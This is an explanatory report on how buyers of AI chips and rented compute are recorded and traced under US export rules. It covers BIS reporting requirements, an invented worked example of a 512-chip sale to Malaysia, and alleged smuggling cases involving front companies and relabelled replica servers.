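# Confidential records of AI chip and compute buyers, and how the last purchaser is identified

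## What purchaser records are and what finding the last purchaser means

A purchaser record states who acquired a given item or quantity, from whom and when. Companies that sell AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models, keep these records to bill customers, honour warranties and comply with export law. Compute providers, which rent out computing power from chips they own or operate, keep similar records of their customers. Most of these records are commercial secrets.

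Outsiders want to see purchaser records in two situations. In the first, an AI chip turns up where it should not be, such as a country to which it can't be exported without a licence, and an investigator wants to know who bought it. In the second, an unknown party trains a large model, and a regulator wants to know who rented the machines. In both cases, some company probably has the answer in its files, but it is hard to find out which company and get it to reply.

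In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters tried to identify the buyer of a server rack, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A Shanghai company had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the loan filings gave its serial number. A rack of that model contains 72 Blackwell chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and US rules have always forbidden shipping those chips to China without a licence. The reporters looked up the serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. They asked Gigabyte who it had sold the rack to and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy, so the reporters knew the rack's location and maker but not its buyer.

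### One chip and the companies that handle it

Nvidia has no factories of its own and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, to make its chips (Fortune, 2024). The foundry etches the circuits onto wafers, and packaging then joins several pieces of silicon with fast memory into one finished processor. The foundry and the packaging firm (TSMC does much of both) need to know which designer placed the order and how many wafers it wants. They have no business reason to know which data centre will get a particular chip.

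For some chips the chain is very short. Google and Amazon design processors with the help of partners such as Broadcom and Marvell, then deploy them in their own infrastructure, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, assigns those chips to the two companies. No outside purchaser is involved, at least until Google or Amazon rents out computing time.

In its report for the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, which buy through direct customers. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, cloud companies and some AI developers. Nvidia has its own invoices for sales to direct customers, but it calls its revenue figure for indirect customers "an estimation", based on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources.

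Next, the server maker builds the chips into servers and racks, gives each machine its own serial number, and sells it to a distributor or a data-centre operator. One rack's serial number therefore covers dozens of chips. Anyone who finds a chip removed from a rack would need the server maker's list of which chips went into which machine, if the maker kept one. The distributor knows its own customer, and the data-centre operator knows which machines it houses and who pays to use them.

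The chain of purchasers often ends with a customer who rents chips. Most AI development takes place on rented chips that the developer uses remotely, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour), so they have to track how much each customer uses. The customer's rental account is therefore a purchaser record for an amount of computing, but it doesn't have to identify the physical chips used.

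Each company reliably knows who it bought from and who it sold to. Even Nvidia knows much less about parties further along the chain. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its accounts for the year to January 2026, puts $42.3 billion of revenue under Taiwan because the customers have their headquarters there. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Its quarterly report mentions an unnamed AI research company that accounted for a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, so one of the largest users of the chips may not appear on Nvidia's invoices.

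Nvidia could not tell from invoices alone who was further down the supply chain, and has reportedly tried other ways to find out. Tom's Hardware describes staff visits to customers' data centres, checks on contracts and interviews with end users.

### Kinds of record, and what a trace is

A record's usefulness depends first on what it is tied to. A **serial-number record** is a sales record tied to one item. A **lot record** is tied to a production batch, so one code covers many identical items. Suppose a maker stamps the same code on 10,000 items and sells them through dealers to 200 buyers. The code on a recovered item can narrow the search only to those 200, so a search by lot can end in a list of last legal purchasers, whereas a search by serial number can end in one buyer.

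Without either kind of code, an investigator has only the model name. The Shanghai filings also covered 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. Their model names pointed to Gigabyte, but the filings gave no serial numbers, and Bloomberg called these servers harder to trace. Missing serial numbers also make totals harder to estimate. Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling uses evidence of diversion and evidence from the resale market inside China, and it warns that some of the same chips probably appear in both. Serial numbers in both sets of evidence would let an analyst remove the duplicates.

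An essay in Asterisk states that manufacturers already tag advanced chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. Sastry and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a physical identifier can be added to each chip cheaply and safely. The two positions are compatible if a number can be good enough for warranty claims without surviving an owner's attempt to remove it. Server labels are even easier to remove. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* mentions a surveillance video, released by US officials, of a person loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer.

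Purchaser records also differ in where they are kept. **Distributed records** are records that each seller keeps and produces when asked. A **central repository** is one database to which all sellers report. Judging by the Shanghai case, sales records for AI servers are distributed. The reporters had to approach the maker, which did not answer. If it had, they would have had to approach the maker's customer, and so on. One refusal or lost file stops such a search. A central repository removes that weakness and is the idea behind proposals for a register of chip owners, but a single leak from it could expose every buyer.

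A **trace** means following an item from its maker through successive sales records to the last purchaser. The investigator starts with an item found at the end of that chain, so they must first work back to the maker. In Shanghai, the reporters used the serial number to work back to Gigabyte, and a trace could have begun only there.

### The last purchaser and the present holder

The **last purchaser** is the last buyer listed in the lawful sales records. The **present holder** is whoever physically controls the item now, regardless of the records. The two are the same when a data-centre company buys servers, installs them and keeps them, but they can differ in several ways.

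*Resale.* Aperia Cloud Services, a company in Singapore, bought 22 Dell servers containing Nvidia's H800 chips, and the servers reportedly ended up with a firm in Shanghai, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Unlike in the Gigabyte case, the reporters had a source familiar with Dell's sale who could confirm the serial numbers. This allowed them to identify the last purchaser and an apparent present holder, but not how the servers got from one to the other. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

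The identity of the last purchaser also depends on how many companies' records the investigator can see. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Singapore prosecutors say that two other companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. If the prosecutors are right, an investigator with only the manufacturers' records would identify Aperia as the last purchaser, while one who also had Aperia's records would identify the two companies. Neither finding would prove where the servers are now.

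Theft leaves no sales record, so the trace of a stolen item correctly ends with the victim, who may be able to say when the item disappeared.

If a company leases out a server, the lessor remains the purchaser and the customer holds the machine. If a provider rents out computing time instead, it is both the last purchaser and the present holder, and the party of interest is the user. International Business Times UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced* describes servers that went to Megaspeed and Aolani, two companies that provide cloud services to the Chinese groups Alibaba and ByteDance. According to the article, the Chinese groups did not necessarily receive any hardware. A trace of the servers would correctly end at the cloud companies but would not show who used them. Identifying the users takes the provider's customer records and a know-your-customer (KYC)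 check, in which a seller verifies a customer's identity, owners and intended use.

*Purchase through a shell or a front.* The named buyer may exist mainly on paper, or may never take the goods. In a US case that Engadget summarises, a server maker sold about $2.5 billion of AI servers to a Bangkok company, ostensibly for data centres in Thailand, but the servers allegedly went straight to end users in China. Officials say the Bangkok company lacked the data-centre space for what it bought. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is no red flag. If the allegation holds, every invoice may be in order and the trace will find the last recorded purchaser, but that name will be of little help in finding who has the servers. Some rules therefore also require the name of the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain.

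The choice of what to record can change the apparent buyer, even without any deceit. In November 2025 Nvidia began sorting its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. According to International Business Times UK, the switch revealed a further $7.9 billion of 2024 billings to customers with headquarters in China, although the sales themselves had not changed.

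Finding the present holder usually takes other evidence, such as loan filings, customs entries, an inspection or a stock count. Megaspeed, which is under US investigation and denies wrongdoing, announced in November 2026 that it had hired a law firm to inventory its AI processors. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to work out how restricted chips likely reach Chinese end users. The last purchaser's name is still useful because the investigator can question that party, which can say who it passed the item to or explain why it cannot.

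### What confidentiality protects, and from whom

A system of purchaser records may keep three things secret: the buyer's identity, the quantity and price, and the fact that somebody made a query. It can protect one and expose another.

Sellers keep the **buyer's identity** mainly from competitors, who might court the same customer, and from the public. Nvidia's quarterly report, for example, does not name the three direct customers that together accounted for more than half of its $81.6 billion revenue (21%, 17% and 16%). Readers cannot tell whether these customers are middlemen or end users. Fortune made the same point in 2024 about "Customers A, B, and C". Buyers may also want to stay hidden from other governments, particularly where a purchase reveals something about a country's military or technological plans. Some designs for a central repository try to keep buyers' names from its operator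 as well.

**Quantity and price** can reveal a lot even when the names are removed. In the 2024 quarter that Fortune examined, the three unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Nvidia's revenue, and Fortune took the equal shares as a sign that each was getting as many chips as Nvidia would allot. These figures are more sensitive for rented computing, because the amount a developer uses hints at the size of the model it is training. Sastry and colleagues argue that a regulator who collected such figures would become a uniquely attractive target for commercial and state espionage, and that staff moving between the regulator and competing firms could take valuable knowledge with them. These risks are hypothetical, with no documented case behind them, but they explain why companies resist reporting.

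Prices also help investigators. A customs document from May 2025 listed a shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai as "storage chassis" at $264,108 per unit. Bloomberg judged that price far too high for storage chassis but in line with servers built around restricted Nvidia chips. Investigators could not have seen this discrepancy if a rule had hidden all prices from everyone.

**The fact of a query** can itself be sensitive. When the reporters gave Gigabyte the serial number, they revealed which rack interested them. Nothing suggests that Gigabyte passed this on, but a seller in that position could warn its customer, and an export-control agency with a live investigation has much more to lose from such a warning than a newspaper. The query therefore needs to be hidden from the record keeper. Secrecy also protects the buyer, because news that an agency has asked about a company can damage it before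 anybody has shown that it did anything wrong. Looking up a serial number in a public database reveals less, since anyone may do so for any reason, though the database's operator could still log the search.

### Questions to put to any tracking system

Explosives, firearms, prescription drugs and radioactive sources raise the same problems, and all had tracking systems before the trade in AI chips began. The answers to five questions show where the systems differ.

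- **Who writes the record?** It may be the maker, every seller along the chain, or the holder. The writer's incentives matter, since a seller who profits from a doubtful sale is also the one who describes it.
- **Where does the record sit?** Each seller may keep its own, or all of them may report to a central repository run by a government, an industry body or an international organisation.
- **Who may query it, and on what ground?** A system may require an item in hand, an open criminal investigation or a court order, or it may allow general searches by buyer's name.
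- **What stays secret, and from whom?** The answer has to cover identity, quantity and price, and the query itself.
- **How often does a trace find the last purchaser?** A success rate means little until one knows what it counts. Leaving out the requests with an unreadable serial number raises the rate without improving the system, and a list of 200 possible buyers is a much weaker result than one name.

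## What United States export rules record about buyers of AI chips

United States export law requires companies that sell AI chips abroad to keep records of their buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on chips, enforces this through the Export Administration Regulations. As of December 2026, the information is held in sellers' own files, shipment filings, licence applications and several kinds of periodic report. The newest report, which BIS introduced in November 2026, is the closest to a register of buyers, but it covers only sales in five countries to American companies or their subsidiaries.

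### Sellers' files, shipment filings and licence applications

Part 762 of the regulations requires an exporter to keep its records of a sale for five years, including the contracts, correspondence, invoices, accounts and other papers it made or received. The period runs from the export, any reexport or diversion the exporter knows of, or the end of the transaction, whichever comes last. The exporter must let BIS and other authorised agencies inspect and copy the records. Once an agency has asked for a record, the exporter can't destroy it without that agency's written permission.

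These records are distributed, and BIS can demand them. Gigabyte could decline to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack in Shanghai, whereas an exporter that refused to give BIS a record it had to keep would be breaking the law. But part 762 mainly requires keeping papers, not writing new ones, so a seller that never listed the serial numbers in a consignment may have no list to show an inspector.

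For controlled goods such as AI chips, the exporter or its agent must also file a data record called Electronic Export Information with the government before the goods leave the country. The record includes the name of the ultimate consignee, the party abroad due to receive the goods, along with the quantity, value and export classification. Census Bureau rules already required the consignee's name and address when declarations were on paper. All the filings go into one government system, so officials can search them without contacting the seller.

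The filings cover only goods that leave the United States. A sale between two companies inside the country doesn't produce one, and a server built in Taiwan can go to Malaysia without one. US law can still govern the shipment to Malaysia, because a foreign-made chip that falls under US export regulations stays under them after it is built into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

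When a sale needs a licence, BIS learns the proposed buyer's name before the goods ship. Applications for the main classes of AI chips and servers must include purchase orders, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026. A purchase order normally comes from the buyer, so BIS usually gets at least one document that the seller didn't write.

### Reports on chip designers

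BIS also collects regular reports from foundries on some of the chip designers they work for. It began doing so under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an interim final rule, meaning it could take effect while BIS was still inviting comments. BIS presented the rule as help for foundries and packaging firms that had asked for clearer procedures for checking customers.

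Under the rule, if a foundry or packaging firm wants to export certain advanced logic chips, BIS presumes that they are data-centre AI chips and subject to the licence rules for those chips. BIS (2026) later summarised the three ways to overcome that presumption, which involve an "approved" designer, an approved packaging firm or an "authorized" designer. Approved designers have applied to BIS and been added to its list. Authorized designers qualify by meeting criteria in the regulations, so BIS may know much less about them.

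Foundries report on authorized designers every quarter. They may leave out any designer that is also on BIS's approved list, so in practice the reports focus on newer or less familiar companies. BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*, the part of the regulations on reporting duties, requires the designer's name, address and contact, the product names and the number of chips sold in the quarter. The first reports covered 15 January to 30 April 2025. Later ones are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

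The foundry must also complete a form of 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. The questions include whether the designer has no website, has given a freight forwarder as the final destination, is ordering a quantity that doesn't fit its size or is paying above the market price. The foundry must check whether the designer has any parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. For every "yes", the foundry must explain how it resolved the problem.

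A form like this might catch a sham design company. It is much less useful for finding the last purchaser, because it covers the designer but doesn't name the companies that buy the finished chips. The foundry also provides the answers about its own paying customer.

Under the November 2026 rule, designers from many countries, including Israel, can no longer qualify as authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These designers now need BIS's approval, or the foundry needs a licence to ship their chips. BIS will presumably learn about them from applications instead of quarterly reports.

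### Buyer checks for licences to China

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that BIS would refuse license applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau. BIS now reviews these applications case by case if the applicant meets several conditions, some of which require information about buyers.

The version of the rule that the Federal Register posted for public inspection includes a condition that the ultimate consignee will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The law firm Pillsbury also lists the physical security of the chips among the requirements for the end user. The rule thus leaves much of the checking to the recipient in China, whose conduct BIS is worried about.

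The rules also cap total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States for domestic use. If a company has shipped 200,000 units of a chip to American users, it may ship up to 100,000 to China and Macau. To calculate the limit, the company has to know where its chips are used. Nvidia only estimates its revenue from indirect customers, so its American total could also be partly an estimate.

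Finally, a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export. No company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control the laboratory. According to Pillsbury, the laboratory can choose a representative sample from a batch instead of testing every chip, so the testing doesn't necessarily produce a record of each chip.

### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026, also as an interim final rule. It responds to a change in where chips were going. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies based in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent the use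 of remote access to get around existing restrictions.

One part of the rule, section 744.24, requires a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Another part addresses diversion of the chips themselves by requiring a licence to ship advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight also describe a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only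 preapproved companies.

The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for these chips worldwide. BIS never enforced it.

A seller needs no licence under the five-country requirement if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the monthly reports under section 743.10 are filed. BIS therefore gets a report after the chips have moved to a data centre with an American parent, whereas if the parent is Malaysian, for example, it sees an application beforehand and can refuse it.

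According to National Law Review, the reports are due by the first business day of the following month and must give:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users;
- the export classification, product name and SKU (stock-keeping unit, a seller's code for one version of a product);
- total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules;
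- the quantity and the transaction date.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the reports. A reexporter ships goods from one foreign country to another, and a transferor passes them on within a foreign country. National Law Review's summary is less specific about who must file, and advises companies that rely on the exclusion to prepare for the reports. Morrison Foerster's reading makes sense because these parties would otherwise need a licence. It would also cover the server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia without an American export filing.

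National Law Review's list does not include serial numbers. If the list is complete, BIS collects less about individual AI chips than about some other goods. Its older reporting rules require serial numbers for certain high-performance computers and for large exports of thermal cameras, even though the camera rule applies to sales to friendly countries. Reports under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on controlling exports of arms and of goods with both civil and military uses, are less detailed still and do not name the buyer.

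| Report | Who files | Information about the buyer | Serial numbers | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive goods under the Wassenaar Arrangement (743.1) | Exporter | Country only | No | Twice a year |
| High-performance computers to certain countries (743.2) | Exporter | End user's name, address and contact | Yes | By the end of the month after export |
| Exports of more than 100 thermal cameras (743.3) | Exporter | Name, address and telephone number of the consignee or end user | Yes, if the camera has one | Twice a year |
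| Advanced chips made for authorized designers (743.9) | Foundry | Designer's name, address and contact, with the vetting form | No | Quarterly |
| AI chips to US-owned buyers in the five countries (743.10) | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | Parties, ultimate parents and additional end users | Not on the published list of fields | Monthly |

BIS could still ask for more information. It is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and warns that its separate instructions for the exclusion reports may change.

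The rule also gives exporters a reason to review their records of past sales. Since October 2023 the regulations have required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and many companies took this to mean an entity that would receive the chips. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that the phrase always also covered such an entity if it bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose the violation themselves. An exporter should still have the records of a sale from November 2023, because the five-year record-keeping period won't end before late 2028.

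### A sale of 512 chips to Malaysia

Suppose Pecan Components, an American distributor, sells 512 chips on 10 December 2026 to Johor Compute, a Malaysian data-centre company owned by Alamo Data, which has its headquarters in Texas. All three companies are invented. Because Alamo has its headquarters in the United States, the sale qualifies for the exclusion that Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes, and Pecan needs no licence under the five-country rule if it files its report.

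TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Suppose each chip can perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and the 512 chips together have a TPP of 8,192,000. Pecan's report might then look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | Pecan Components (seller); Johor Compute (buyer and ultimate consignee) |
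| Ultimate parents | Pecan has no parent; Alamo Data, Texas, for Johor Compute |
| Ultimate destination | Johor Compute's data centre, Malaysia |
| Additional end users | None |
| Export classification | 3A090.a |
| Product name and SKU | P1 accelerator, P1-80 |
| TPP | 16,000 per chip |
| Quantity | 512 |
| Transaction date | 10 December 2026 |

The report is due on Monday 4 January 2027, the first business day of the month. BIS can see from it who bought the chips, who owns the buyer, how many chips it bought and where they were supposed to go. BIS could also add up the monthly reports and notice if Johor Compute was buying more chips than its building could hold or its power supply could run.

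Suppose that police find one P1 chip with a readable serial number in Shenzhen in June 2027. BIS can search its reports for P1-80, but every chip of that version has the same SKU. If 30 buyers in the five countries reported 60,000 of these chips, the search produces 30 candidates. It also misses buyers outside the reporting system, including those in the United States. A lot code would usually narrow the search further.

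To do better, BIS needs the companies' own files. The chip's maker may be able to match the serial number to its sale to Pecan. Pecan may then be able to match it to Johor Compute's order, but only if Pecan recorded which chips went into which consignment. If it didn't, BIS knows only that the chip passed through Pecan, and has a list of Pecan's customers. BIS can then use the monthly report to see which of those customers bought the right product at about the right time.

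Tracing one chip to Johor Compute would not establish where the other 511 are. If Johor Compute lawfully sold 128 chips to another American-owned company in Malaysia, it would be a transferor and, on Morrison Foerster's reading, would file its own report. BIS could then infer that Johor Compute should have 384 left, but not which ones. Pecan's report would be accurate either way, but if Johor Compute sold the 128 chips secretly, it would file nothing and BIS's records would still show 512.

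Remote use raises a similar difficulty. Pecan's report has a field for additional end users, but it describes the sale as it stood in December, and a data centre's customers can change many times after that. The report also has no field for price, so BIS would have to use the export filing or Pecan's invoices to find an odd price like the one that made Bloomberg suspicious of the "storage chassis".

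Malaysia also has some records. In July 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (2025) issued a directive requiring permits for advanced AI chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. Companies that evade the requirement or make false declarations can face enforcement under the country's Strategic Trade Act. If Johor Compute openly sent its chips abroad, Malaysian officials would have a record of it, but they don't get a list of the chips that stay in the country.

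Malaysia has reportedly also announced that data centres will have to disclose the graphics processors (GPUs) they import. This requirement could produce that list, but its terms and legal status remain unconfirmed, and the permit directive is not evidence that it is in force. If it takes effect, either government could compare Johor Compute's declaration in Malaysia with Pecan's report in Washington, but only if the other government shared its data.

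### Who may see the data

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the regulations, requires the Commerce Department to withhold information that it obtains through licence applications, record-keeping and reporting requirements, and enforcement. Members of the public can't get this information with a freedom-of-information request, and the Secretary of Commerce may release it only after deciding that release is in the national interest. Section 743.10 is a reporting requirement, so the Act should protect Pecan's report from competitors who would like to know whether Johor Compute is buying, and how much.

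Title 13 of the United States Code, which governs the Census Bureau, separately protects export filings. It exempts them from public disclosure unless the Secretary finds that keeping them secret would be contrary to the national interest.

Companies don't have to request confidentiality for these records, but they do for comments on the November rule. BIS instructs commenters to mark confidential pages, justify the secrecy and supply a public version. It will publish any file whose name doesn't start with the right letters, so a chip seller that explains in a comment how the reports would expose its customers could reveal those customers by misnaming the file.

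The law lets several parts of the government see the records. A congressional committee with jurisdiction over export controls can obtain them if its chair or senior minority member asks. The committee may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also has access. Federal officials who obtain information relevant to enforcement must give it to the agencies responsible, within limits that protect intelligence sources and investigations. These provisions do not give foreign governments, rival sellers or journalists a right to search the records.

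Where a record is kept also affects who finds out about a search. BIS can look up Johor Compute in its monthly reports without telling anyone outside the government, but it can't get serial numbers from Pecan's files without alerting Pecan.

The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, sued the Commerce Department for information about export licence applications. In 2003, a federal appeals court held that the department could withhold the information. The judges had to decide whether the confidentiality clause of an earlier statute still applied after that statute had lapsed.

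In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release BIS data on licences to supply two Chinese companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Over about six months, BIS had approved 113 licences worth some $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. A licence only permits a sale, so the public still didn't know how much either company had bought.

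## Smuggled AI servers and the limits of the recorded buyer

Since late 2025, US prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling AI chips to China. They say the defendants used documents that named an acceptable buyer or destination, while the chips went elsewhere. Two men have pleaded guilty, but most of the charges remain allegations.

The table compares two of the cases. The facts of the first case come from the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The facts of the second come from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, and the status of that case comes from Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

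| | Florida case, November 2025 | New York case, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer on paper | Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa | "Company-1", in Southeast Asia |
| Alleged recipient | Unnamed parties in China, by way of Malaysia and Thailand | Unnamed customers in China |
| Quantity | 400 Nvidia A100 chips exported; ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips stopped | About $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million of servers allegedly diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 |
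| Evidence against the papers | The buyer did no property business | Surveillance footage of people preparing replica servers |
| Status | Four people arrested and charged; no convictions as of November 2025 | One guilty plea and one plea of not guilty; the third defendant had not appeared in court as of October 2026 |

### A property company that bought chips

Prosecutors describe Janford Realtor as a front that two of the four defendants owned and controlled. It allegedly got its chips through an Alabama electronics company whose owner is also a defendant. If the prosecutors are right, the seller who wrote the purchaser record was part of the scheme and had no reason to ask why a property company wanted AI chips.

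The purchaser record may have been accurate. A trace of an A100 found in China could have led to the Alabama company and then to Janford, the correct last purchaser. The alleged lies were about where the chips were going. A sale from Alabama to Florida needs no export filing, so the government's first record would have been whatever the exporter declared when the chips left the country.

A basic check on the buyer would have raised questions. In FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, Greg Kehoe, the US attorney in Florida, asked why a Tampa realty company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious. They learned enough to stop the third and fourth shipments, but the 400 A100s had already gone.

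### Replica servers in a warehouse

The New York case involves a much larger buyer. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The buyer, Company-1, which Engadget places in Bangkok, ordered servers supposedly for its own use. Many went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes for China.

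As Company-1's orders grew, the maker's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. They say Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

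The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for the maker's inspectors, including at an audit in August 2025. They reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December, after Sun and another broker had moved serial-number labels onto the replicas and their boxes. An inspector who compared those labels with the sales records could have found a perfect match, because that comparison doesn't show whether a label is still on the machine the seller put it on.

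Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw denies the charges, and his trial was set for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

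A case in Houston also involved false labels. A Texas businessman named Hsu and his company pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. An undercover agent at a New Jersey warehouse saw workers put a fake company's labels on Nvidia processors, CyberScoop reported. One worker told investigators that the instructions came through an encrypted group chat and the pay was in cash.

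Two other men in the Houston case were due to stand trial in June 2026, but the judge postponed it without setting a new date. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* quotes a former prosecutor who thought the government was "sending mixed messages" about export controls. The government had by then agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s, one of the chips in the case, to approved Chinese customers.

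In October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of a California company with sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using papers that named permissible end users, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. A separate case from March 2026 is easy to confuse with Liaw's because both have three defendants and a route through Southeast Asia. It concerns an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips and send them through Thailand, according to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged With Conspiring* (2026).

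### How many chips are diverted

Prosecutions are a poor guide to the total amount of smuggling because they cover only the schemes that investigators found. Prosecutors also mostly measure smuggling in dollars and sometimes combine completed exports with attempts. The $2.5 billion in the New York case is the value of everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors gave a figure for actual diversion only for a few weeks in 2025.

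The "storage chassis" that went from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025 had a declared price of $264,108. At that price, and assuming eight chips per server, $510 million would buy roughly 1,900 servers, or 15,000 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy roughly 9,500 servers, or 76,000 chips. Servers with newer chips cost more, so the real numbers could be much lower.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made a broader estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they worked from press reports and other public evidence. A reported deal may never have happened, two reports may describe the same chips, and the number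 of chips in unreported deals has to be guessed.

If the New York allegations are true and the conversion above is about right, one buyer diverted more chips in a few weeks of 2025 than the low end of that range for all of 2024. The comparison is between different years, but the low end now looks hard to believe. The case is much less informative about the high end.

### Checking on site

BIS can check a buyer in person before granting a licence, or visit after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. Company-1 allegedly prepared for the second kind of visit, a post-shipment verification, in December 2025.

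BIS has had few people to do this work. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five countries BIS singled out in November 2026 for their high risk of diversion. The staffing figure is more than a year old, but BIS would need many more officers to inspect even the larger data centres there regularly. Officers would also have to do more on each visit than walk past the boxes. For example, they could ask to see the servers running and read the serial numbers stored in the hardware.

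Finding a suspicious buyer doesn't guarantee quick action either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays New York Times reporting that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company that supplied computing to Chinese groups, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. Commerce didn't put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed parties, until 23 November 2026. The listing can prevent further lawful sales to Megaspeed, but it doesn't locate the chips it already has.

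### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification is a way to check where a chip is without visiting it. In one common design, each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server times the exchange.

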